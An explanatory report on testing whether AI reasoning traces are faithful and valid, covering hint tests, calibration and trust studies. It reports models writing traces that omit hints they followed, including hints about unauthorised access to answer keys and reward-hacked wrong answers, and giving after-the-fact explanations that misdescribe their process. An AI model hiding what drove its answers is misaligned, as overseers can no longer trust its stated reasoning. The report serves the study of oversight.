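# How to check whether an AI system's stated reasoning is faithful and valid

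## What faithful and valid reasoning mean

The reasoning an AI system writes out before its answer is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the answer. It is valid if each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. Neither property guarantees the other, and they require different tests.

The AI systems in this report are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text a model receives is the prompt, which contains the question and anything else a user or developer has included, such as documents, instructions or somebody's notes. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model produces each token based on all the text before it, so the trace becomes part of the input for the final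 answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is useful because one pass through a model's network allows only a fixed amount of sequential computation, while a written trace lets the model record a partial result and continue from there for as long as the problem requires.

Evaluators usually split a trace into steps. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), simple rules such as starting a new step at each sentence or blank line can be enough, although models differ in how much they put into one step.

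### The jacket example

A jacket costs $80. The shop takes off 25% and adds 10% tax to the reduced price. How much does the customer pay? A quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves $60. Tax on $60 is $6, and the total is $66.

Suppose that the prompt also contains a colleague's note with the figure $66 on it. A model might then produce any of the following.

| Trace as written | What produced the answer | Faithful? | Valid? |
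|---|---|---|---|
| 25% off $80 is $60. Adding 10% tax gives $66. | The model worked out 60 and used it to get 66 | Yes | Yes |
| 25% off $80 is $60. Adding 10% tax gives $66. | The model copied 66 from the note, then wrote correct steps | No | Yes |
| 25% off and 10% on makes 15% off. 15% off $80 is $68. | The model really did net the percentages | Yes | No |
| 25% of $80 is $24, which leaves $56. Adding 10 for tax gives $66. | Either these steps or the note | Open | No |

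### Faithfulness and plausibility

The first two traces are identical word for word, but only the first is faithful, so faithfulness cannot be determined from the trace alone. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines faithfulness as a relation between the trace and the model's internal computation.

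Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) documents a case much like the copied answer. Researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not how the model had added them. This was an explanation given after the fact, not a reasoning trace, but the researchers saw something similar in traces. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

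*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Much later work has adopted this distinction. The paper discusses explanations of language-processing systems in general, and its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because it can have legal consequences. The copied jacket answer is harmless only because the note happened to be right.

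Plausibility is not a guide to validity either. Offsetting one percentage against the other is an easy mistake, and a reader in a hurry may well accept it.

### Validity and soundness

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the usual definition of validity in logic: an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises need not be true. For example, the argument "all toasters are items made of gold, and all items made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid even though its premises are false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If the customer misread a $90 price tag as $80, the reasoning from 80 to 60 to 66 is still valid, but it is not sound.

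People who evaluate AI reasoning use "valid" a little more loosely than logicians do, because a step such as "25% of 80 is 20" holds by the rules of arithmetic and not by logical form alone. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey found that evaluators require a step to be correct in mathematics and formal logic. For factual and commonsense questions, evaluators ask whether the earlier steps entail it or, in some studies, only whether it avoids contradicting them, which is a much weaker test. Lee and Hockenmaier also distinguish validity from groundedness, which means that a step is true to the information in the prompt. A trace that starts from a price of $90 when the prompt gives $80 is ungrounded, even if the steps from there to $67.50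 and $74.25 are valid.

In the trace that ends at $68, the first step is invalid. It subtracts one percentage from the other, but the 25% applies to $80 and the 10% to $60. The next step follows correctly from the first. A step-by-step check can thus find where the reasoning went wrong.

In the trace with the $24 discount, the discount and the tax are each $4 too large, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Anyone who checks only that answer will miss both errors. Such cases can be common on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) collected model-written solutions to mathematics problems and had annotators mark the errors. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step ranged from 3.5% on the easiest problem set to 51.8% on an olympiad-level set. Models have become far stronger since, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current error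 rates.

### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

Faithfulness is at bottom a question of cause and effect. The prompt can affect the answer through the written steps: the model reads the price, writes 60, and computes 66 from the 60. It can also affect the answer by a route that bypasses them: the model picks up 66 from the note, and the steps play no part. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, build their account on this picture. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, a faithful trace carries the relevant information along P → C → A, while an unfaithful one leaves open a shortcut P → A. They set three conditions:

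- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so little doubt remains about the answer once one knows the trace.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I stands for mutual information. Once one knows the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so that changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can meet some of these and fail others. Suppose the note said $70, and the model wrote correct steps to 66 and then answered 70. The trace would be visibly incomplete, because the answer would follow something in the prompt that the trace leaves out. The copied 66 is harder to catch. Its trace leads to the answer, so it is sufficient, and an observer can predict the answer from the trace without looking at the note. But the trace is not necessary, because the model would have answered 66 whatever the steps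 contained. Jia and colleagues point out that transcripts alone cannot show whether a trace is necessary, so testing this requires changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, reproduced the two routes in small language models trained from scratch on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 counts as 96. A model can compute the last number from the middle expression in one operation or from the first expression in two. On error-free chains, both methods produce the same text and fit the training data perfectly. The models learned to use the middle step, which the researchers attribute to training's bias towards the simpler rule. But when corrupted middle steps in the training data exceeded a critical rate, the models still wrote the middle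 step but computed the answer without it. The models had only three layers and the chains only one intermediate step, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often large models bypass their traces. It does show that ordinary training on imperfect data can produce a bypass, even with no incentive to mislead.

### Incomplete traces, single traces and averages

A model may use both routes at once, which is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Another, from Jacovi and Goldberg, is that an explanation only approximates the process it explains and necessarily loses information, so practically every explanation would fail a yes-or-no standard that allows no loss.

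A trace that omits something that influenced the answer does not necessarily misreport the steps it includes. Some tests add a hint to the prompt, meaning material that points to a particular answer, and count a trace as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a trace compresses a widely distributed computation into a short linear story, so omissions are to be expected. For example, suppose the colleague's note is the hint and the question leaves open which price the tax applies to. Taxing the original price would give 60 + 8 = 68. A model that sees $66 on the note might therefore decide to tax the reduced price, write 80, 60, 66, and compute its answer from those steps. The trace omits the note but accurately shows the steps that produced the answer.

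Zaman and Srivastava found experimentally that hints a trace doesn't mention can still affect the answer partly through the written reasoning. They don't conclude that traces are generally faithful, only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. This seems right, but whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs the trace for. The omitted influence may be what someone supervising a model most needs to know, and a reader of the jacket trace would surely want to know that the note had made the difference.

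Asking whether a single trace is faithful is different from asking how often a model's traces are faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that most research measures averages, whereas a user is reading one particular trace. If a model copies from notes in one jacket problem out of ten, its traces are faithful 90% of the time. That figure may help a company decide whether to deploy the model, but someone reading a single trace still does not know whether it is one of the unfaithful ones.

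### What a checker can observe

A reader can often check validity from the text alone. Anyone can recompute 80 × 0.75 and 60 × 1.10, and the result is the same regardless of who or what wrote the steps. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recalculating the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an AI agent's logged actions. They treat a judge's assessment against a list of criteria as a fallback that gives weaker evidence.

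The text is not always enough, however, because ordinary language leaves premises unstated and allows more than one reading. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" may mean that the royal couple are dignitaries on a visit or that they are calling on other dignitaries, and what follows depends on which is meant. The open question about the tax is the same kind of problem. A checker has to choose a reading first and may choose the wrong one.

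The problem is harder for faithfulness. Ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether an explanation is faithful, would require observing the process that led to the answer, which Shen and colleagues treat as unobservable. Human judges cannot provide it either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need the explanation.

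Access to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, makes all the intermediate values available, but turning them into a readable line of reasoning is still a research problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers therefore use proxies for faithfulness. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

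### Which property, and what access

A checker should decide which property to test for before choosing a test. This is harder than it should be because many authors use "faithfulness" for something close to validity. Lee and Hockenmaier report that its most common meaning is logical consistency with the prompt and the previous steps. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) separates "causal faithfulness" from "observable faithfulness", and uses the second term for reasoning that is logically valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. The trace that netted the percentages would fail by this second definition, although it reports exactly what the model did. Shen and colleagues had annotators mark traces as unfaithful for logical gaps as well as for after-the-fact justification, so their count of 185 correct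 answers with unfaithful traces partly reflects poor logic. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) treats faithfulness as several related constructs and warns against directly comparing figures from papers that classified traces by different methods.

The other matter is access, which comes in roughly three levels. At the lowest, the checker has only text. This can be enough to check validity, and a checker who can also send new prompts may vary the note and see whether the answer follows it. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of text: the raw trace, a provider's summary of it, and the explanation shown in a user interface. They warn that a summary may drop hesitation and backtracking and add coherence that the original lacked. For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic's documentation describes thinking text that is hidden by default, with a summary available on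 request.

At the next level, the checker controls the trace and can replace the 60 with 50, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes to 55. With access to the weights, the checker can also look for the 60 inside the network, or suppress it and see what happens. Developers of many leading models do not share their weights, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, so outside researchers often have to work without them. Someone who has only a stored summary of the jacket trace can confirm that 80, 60 and 66 are consistent, but cannot tell whether the model ever used the 60.

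## How checking reasoning differs from explainability, calibration and trust research

Three related fields also study whether people should rely on an AI system. Explainability researchers study what a model's output depended on, calibration researchers study whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and trust researchers study how people respond to what the system shows them. A system can get a good result in any of these fields even when its reasoning trace is neither faithful nor valid, though people can easily mistake that result for evidence of faithfulness or validity.

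### Explainability

Feature attribution, a common family of explanation methods, scores each input token by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. Sun describes several ways to compute the scores. A researcher can delete or mask one token at a time and measure how much the output changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's internal representation, or fit a simple model that approximates the large one on inputs similar to the one being explained. The highest-scoring tokens form a highlight, which serves as the explanation.

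Researchers usually test whether a highlight is faithful by changing the input. Let x be the whole input, r the highlighted words, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives its original answer y.

- **Comprehensiveness** is p(y | x) − p(y | x without r). The researcher deletes the highlighted words, and a large drop in probability indicates that the model needed them.
- **Sufficiency** is p(y | x) − p(y | r). The researcher keeps only the highlighted words, and a small drop indicates that they were enough.

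The model that answered $68 for the jacket subtracted the 10% tax from the 25% discount. Suppose it gives this answer with probability 0.90, and an attribution method highlights "$80", "25%" and "10%". If the probability falls to 0.05 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.85. If the probability is 0.85 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good, and the highlight correctly identifies the numbers the model used, but it doesn't show that the model combined them in the wrong way. A highlight contains no claims or conclusion, so it cannot be valid or invalid.

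The tests also have problems. Deleting the price and percentages from a prompt about a jacket leaves text that no one would write, and the model may lose confidence because the text is strange. Sun lists this problem and two others. A deletion may remove useful context, and each test covers only one kind of dependence between the explanation and the prediction. Some researchers alter the internal representations of the words instead of deleting them, which makes the input less unnatural. Sun also found that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of whether a model had used the context supplied with a question.

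These tests don't work the same way when the explanation is free text that the model wrote. As Sun points out, such an explanation is not part of the input, so a researcher cannot delete it from the input and see how the output changes. It may also contain information that isn't in the prompt. Researchers have instead changed the input and checked whether the explanation mentions the change. They can also edit a reasoning trace, since it feeds into the answer.

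Free text also consists of claims, so a reader can ask whether those claims support the conclusion. This is a question of validity, which comes from logic and applies only to arguments. Faithfulness began as a criterion for explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg's definition applies to highlighted input text as well as to written paragraphs. Both criteria apply to a reasoning trace because it is an argument that people also read as an explanation.

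### The case against treating traces as explanations

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that people should not read reasoning traces as explanations without further evidence. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some high-stakes fields, at 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

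Barez and colleagues start with three requirements for a good justification. Its steps must be procedurally sound, which means that they follow the standards of correct reasoning for the subject. They must also be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Finally, the justification must be complete, which means that it discloses the causes that mattered, though it need not match the internal computation one-to-one. They call a trace faithful only if it meets all three requirements, which makes validity part of faithfulness, as some other definitions do.

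They then collect evidence from other researchers' experiments that traces often fail to show how a model reached its answer. Sometimes a model chooses an answer because of a hint or the order of the options, but its trace gives other reasons. Sometimes it corrects a mistake without mentioning the correction. In their example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the right perimeter. No written step leads from 16 to 13, so the model must have obtained 13 in a way the trace does not show. In other experiments, models solved some problems better when researchers gave them meaningless filler such as dots. Part of the benefit of writing a trace may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from what the steps contain.

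Barez and colleagues cite redundancy as a cause of unfaithful reasoning, along with the mismatch between a distributed computation and a linear trace. A model may have several routes to the same answer. Asked for the square root of 144, it might simultaneously recall the fact, calculate the answer and match the question to similar ones from its training. If a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model can still answer 12 by another route.

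The evidence refutes the assumption that a trace explains the answer just because it looks like an explanation. It does not establish how often the traces of current models mislead, since the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence about internal causes is still emerging and comes mainly from smaller models. Some cases depend on counting a trace as unfaithful when it omits a hint, which other researchers dispute. But the paper's recommendations do not depend on a high failure rate. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping traces as a means of communication, no longer treating them as sufficient for interpretability without additional verification, and developing tests of whether the written steps affect the answer.

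Barez and colleagues discuss the objection that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful, which illustrates why faithfulness and validity need separate checks. For example, a model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use that explanation to verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations may encourage too much trust and hide biases in how the model chooses its answers. The objection is persuasive for the decision about this patient, because the doctor is checking the argument and it matters little where it came from. But whether to use the model on the next thousand patients depends on how it actually chooses its answers, so the reply is persuasive for that decision.

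### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, calls calibration the foundation of reliability, because it lets clinicians know when they can rely on a model's confidence.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

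ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers, so larger bins count for more. An ECE of 0 is perfect. Evaluators often also draw a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about the jacket, and each prompt contains a colleague's note with a proposed answer. The colleague is right 70 times. The model copies the note every time and states 70% confidence, but each of its traces works through the arithmetic without mentioning the note. All the answers fall into one bin, so ECE = (100/100) × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0. The model is perfectly calibrated, but none of its traces is faithful, because they all omit the note and present steps that played no part in producing the answer. At least 30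 of the traces also contain faulty reasoning, because a trace that starts from the right prices and ends at the note's wrong figure must contain an error.

The ECE would still be 0 if the model had written no traces, since the formula uses only confidence and correctness. A model could also have faithful traces and a high ECE. If it described its method accurately in every trace but gave each answer 95% confidence and got only 70% right, its ECE would be 0.25.

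Calibration is easier to check than faithfulness, because the evaluator needs only the correct answers. But it measures past performance on a set of questions, and that performance may depend on something users don't know about. If the colleague leaves and the replacement's notes are right only 40% of the time, the model will still copy them and state 70% confidence. Its ECE will rise to 0.30, and nobody will find out until someone marks the answers. If the trace mentions the notes, users can know beforehand that the model's accuracy depends on them.

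Kelly addresses this danger differently, recommending that a model express more uncertainty when its inputs differ from its training data. Kelly also recommends that health systems review the model's calibration every year and whenever the model or the patients change. Kelly distinguishes intrinsic trust, which clinicians gain when they can interpret a model's outputs and the outputs fit their own reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which rests on evidence that the model performs reliably. In Kelly's view, intrinsic trust encourages clinicians to engage with a system, but hospitals should base the decision to deploy it on extrinsic trust.

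### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust researchers study the people who use a system. They ask participants to rate their trust, or observe behaviour, such as how often participants accept an answer. More trust is not always better, so the usual standard is appropriate reliance, which Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, describe as being able to tell sound output from flawed output and act on the difference. For a system that answers questions, this means accepting the correct answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

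*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how different displays affect this ability. The researchers gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were probably too hard for them to solve themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays.

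| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces increase acceptance of answers whether or not they are correct. In the results, however, acceptance of correct answers rose by almost 15 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed the same. Still, participants who saw a trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. With only 25 people per display, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

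Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of DeepSeek-R1's real traces and for 83.0% of the explanations that argued for its answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those explanations from the question and the answer alone. Participants were thus most likely to feel that they understood DeepSeek-R1's process when they read explanations written without any knowledge of it.

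DeepSeek V3 also wrote the arguments for and against each answer, and people accepted wrong answers least often with this display. If that difference is real, a display can improve how people rely on an AI's answers without reporting anything about the reasoning that produced them. That would be a success for trust research, but it would not be evidence that the AI's stated reasoning is faithful.

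### Why higher trust is not evidence of faithfulness

The tone or conclusion of stated reasoning can affect how much people trust it, but the text may contain no sign that the reasoning is unfaithful, as the two identical jacket traces showed.

Park and colleagues measured how people respond to some of these visible features. They showed each of 800 participants one moral scenario with an image, along with an AI system's reasoning trace and verdict. The researchers had altered some of the traces by removing a premise, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the traces with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing premise. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the unaltered traces.

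Trust ratings correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 for intact traces, whereas people who noticed one gave 1.99. Confident wording made errors harder to notice (40.5% were detected, against 47.0% with neutral wording) but did not change trust. Agreement with the verdict may matter less in arithmetic than on moral questions, which often have no agreed answer. Park and colleagues also could not randomly assign people to notice an error, so the study can't establish that noticing one caused the lower trust. A careful reader could in principle find these errors because they were in the text itself, but would have less chance of finding that an answer was copied when the stated steps are correct.

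People's preferences are no better as a guide, because a format can apparently make reasoning more appealing while making its validity harder to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants reasoning in six formats, some of it with inserted errors. The most popular format, which 26% of participants chose, set out a plan and then carried it out. Participants located the error in 57.1% of the flawed traces in that format, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step reasoning. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct traces in the planned format, compared with 7.7% for the plain one. The sample is small, but the gap in locating errors is large.

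Experience seems to correct misplaced trust only when people get feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without feedback, the assistant persuaded them 38% of the time if it was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that a good track record gave an assistant no advantage without feedback.

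Those participants were talking to an assistant, not reading a trace. People who read traces are in a worse position to learn, because although they may eventually find out whether an answer was right, they will almost never find out whether the trace was faithful.

Information that people can check for themselves may partly replace feedback. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that providing sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones. Poor sources or broken links would presumably not help. Sources help a reader check whether the claims are true, but not whether the model used those sources to reach its answer.

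### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps in a trace the model relied on. They used traces that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 grade-school mathematics problems. They chose a target sentence in a trace, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the target sentence again. They turned off random sampling so that only the removal could change the result. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the removed sentence had influenced the target.

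They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, and gave them the beginning of the changed sentence as a clue. Each person answered 50 questions. The average score was 29.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a scientific education nor more time on a question made a significant difference. Scores depended on the model, with 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3, which is below chance.

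Agreement among readers didn't help much either. At least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions, but that choice was correct on only about 40% of those 25. Lim and colleagues asked their participants which step led most directly to the final answer and found little agreement. Across the six formats, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

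One of Levy and colleagues' questions shows why the task is so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the natural choice is the earlier sentence that gives the distance. Without the filler sentence, the model went on to write something else. After the researchers removed the sentence that gives the distance, the model could presumably still find the distance in the original question.

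The study tested what influenced the next sentence, but as the example shows, a sentence can change what a model writes next without changing its final answer. Readers might do better at identifying the steps that determine the answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a reader's sense of how one step led to another, even in problems the reader could easily solve.

### The four kinds of work compared

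| Kind of work | Question | Object measured | Ground truth | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | What did the output depend on? | Changes in the output when a researcher removes or keeps parts of the input | No direct access, so researchers use proxies | The highlight is accurate, but the model combined the highlighted facts wrongly |
| Calibration | Does stated confidence match accuracy? | Confidence and correctness over many answers | The correct answers | ECE is 0, but every trace omits the cue that the model used |
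| Trust research | Do people rely on the system when they should? | Trust ratings, acceptance of answers and detection of errors | The correct answers, or errors that researchers inserted | People judge answers better with the help of text unrelated to how the model reached them |
| Checking reasoning | Does the trace report what produced the answer, and do its steps support the conclusion? | The trace, its relation to the model's computation, and its individual steps | For faithfulness, no direct access; for validity, the rules of the subject | A trace passes a check of one property and fails on the other |

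## Changing the input to see whether the reasoning reports what mattered

Readers cannot tell from a trace alone what influenced the answer, but a checker who controls the prompt can add an influence and see whether the trace mentions it. The added influence is most often a hint about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete trace would mention it.

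### The hint test step by step

Suppose the jacket question is multiple choice, with the options $60, $66, $68 and $74. The test then goes as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer. The model answers $66.
2. Add the hint and ask again. The prompt now contains a note in which a colleague gives the answer as $68.
3. Keep the item only if it is an influenced case, which means that the model has changed its answer to the hinted one. An item on which the model still answers $66, or moves to $74, does not count.
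4. Read the trace from the run with the hint and decide whether it acknowledges the hint. A trace with the sentence "my colleague got $68, so I'll go with that" does. A trace that subtracts 10% from 25%, takes 15% off $80 and never mentions the note does not.
5. Repeat this with many questions and calculate the acknowledgement rate, F.

F = influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

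A model's answer to the same question may vary between runs, so some switches to the hinted answer would have happened without the hint. In those cases the reasoning trace leaves out no influence of the hint, and counting them makes the model look less faithful than it is. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. Among items where the model's first answer was not the hinted one, p is the share on which it switches to the hinted answer and q is the share on which it switches to some other answer. The number of options is n.

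α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

corrected rate = F / α, up to a maximum of 1

The hint gives the model no reason to make the switches counted in q, so q indicates how often the model changes its answer by chance. These switches are spread over n − 2 options, because q leaves out both the original answer and the hinted one. If a chance switch is equally likely to land on any option, the model switches to the hinted answer by chance at a rate of q / (n − 2). α is therefore the fraction of the cases counted as influenced that the hint really influenced.

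For example, on 1,000 four-option questions like the one about the jacket, a model given the hint might switch to the hinted answer on 200 and to another answer on 80, so p = 0.20 and q = 0.08. About 40 of the 200 switches to the hinted answer are then due to chance, so α = 0.8. If the model acknowledges the hint in 60 of those 200 traces, the raw rate is 60/200, or 30%, and the corrected rate is 60/160, or 37.5%.

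The assumption about chance is doubtful when the hint points to the correct answer. A model that got a question wrong and tries again is more likely to choose the correct option than another wrong one, so the formula underestimates how many switches happen by chance. A checker can avoid this by using only wrong hints, or by asking each question several times without the hint and dropping any that the model ever answers with the hinted option.

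### What researchers have found with hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and added features that favoured one answer. In some prompts, the correct answers to the worked examples were always in the same position, while others included a suggested answer. These features lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but the traces gave other reasons for the answers. As the online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out, this contradicts the simple picture in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone determines the answer.

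Chen and colleagues applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six types of hint, some correct and some deliberately wrong. According to Anthropic's account of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the hints it used, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

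In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a model has to choose which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish, which is wrong. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

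These figures come from two early-2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 cases in which a hint in text form influenced the answer.

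The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, although another way of scoring the same traces gave 82.6%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Young did not correct for chance, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The rates are also less comparable than they look, because each covers only the questions on which that model followed the hint, which ranged from 20.2% to 44.6% of hinted questions across models.

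DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge model applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers gave the same model 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints. Results for this one model range from under 2% to almost 95%, so an acknowledgement rate means little unless the hints, questions and scoring method are also known.

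### The thinking text and the final answer

Many reasoning models produce a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for keywords related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a wrong hint, the keywords appeared as follows:

- in both texts in 32.4% of cases
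- only in the thinking text in 55.4%
- only in the answer in 0.5%
- in neither in 11.8%.

Someone who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of the hints that appear in the thinking text. The gap varied widely between models. Keywords appeared only in the thinking text in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, but 93.0% of its thinking texts did.

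The type of hint mattered too. The table puts the judge model's verdicts from the first study beside the keyword counts from the second.

| What the hint consisted of | Trace acknowledged the hint, according to the judge model | Keywords only in the thinking text |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% | 38.7% |
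| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| A statement that the automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 62.7% |

The results for the professor's opinion depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Keywords appeared in 97.6% of those cases, but the judge model accepted only 53.9% of the traces, because it had to decide whether the trace relied on the professor, not just mentioned one. Keyword searches also make mistakes in both directions, so the size of the gap is approximate. They miss paraphrases, and words on Young's lists such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern" can easily occur in a thinking text of several thousand tokens for reasons unrelated to the hint.

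### Does an unmentioned hint make a trace unfaithful?

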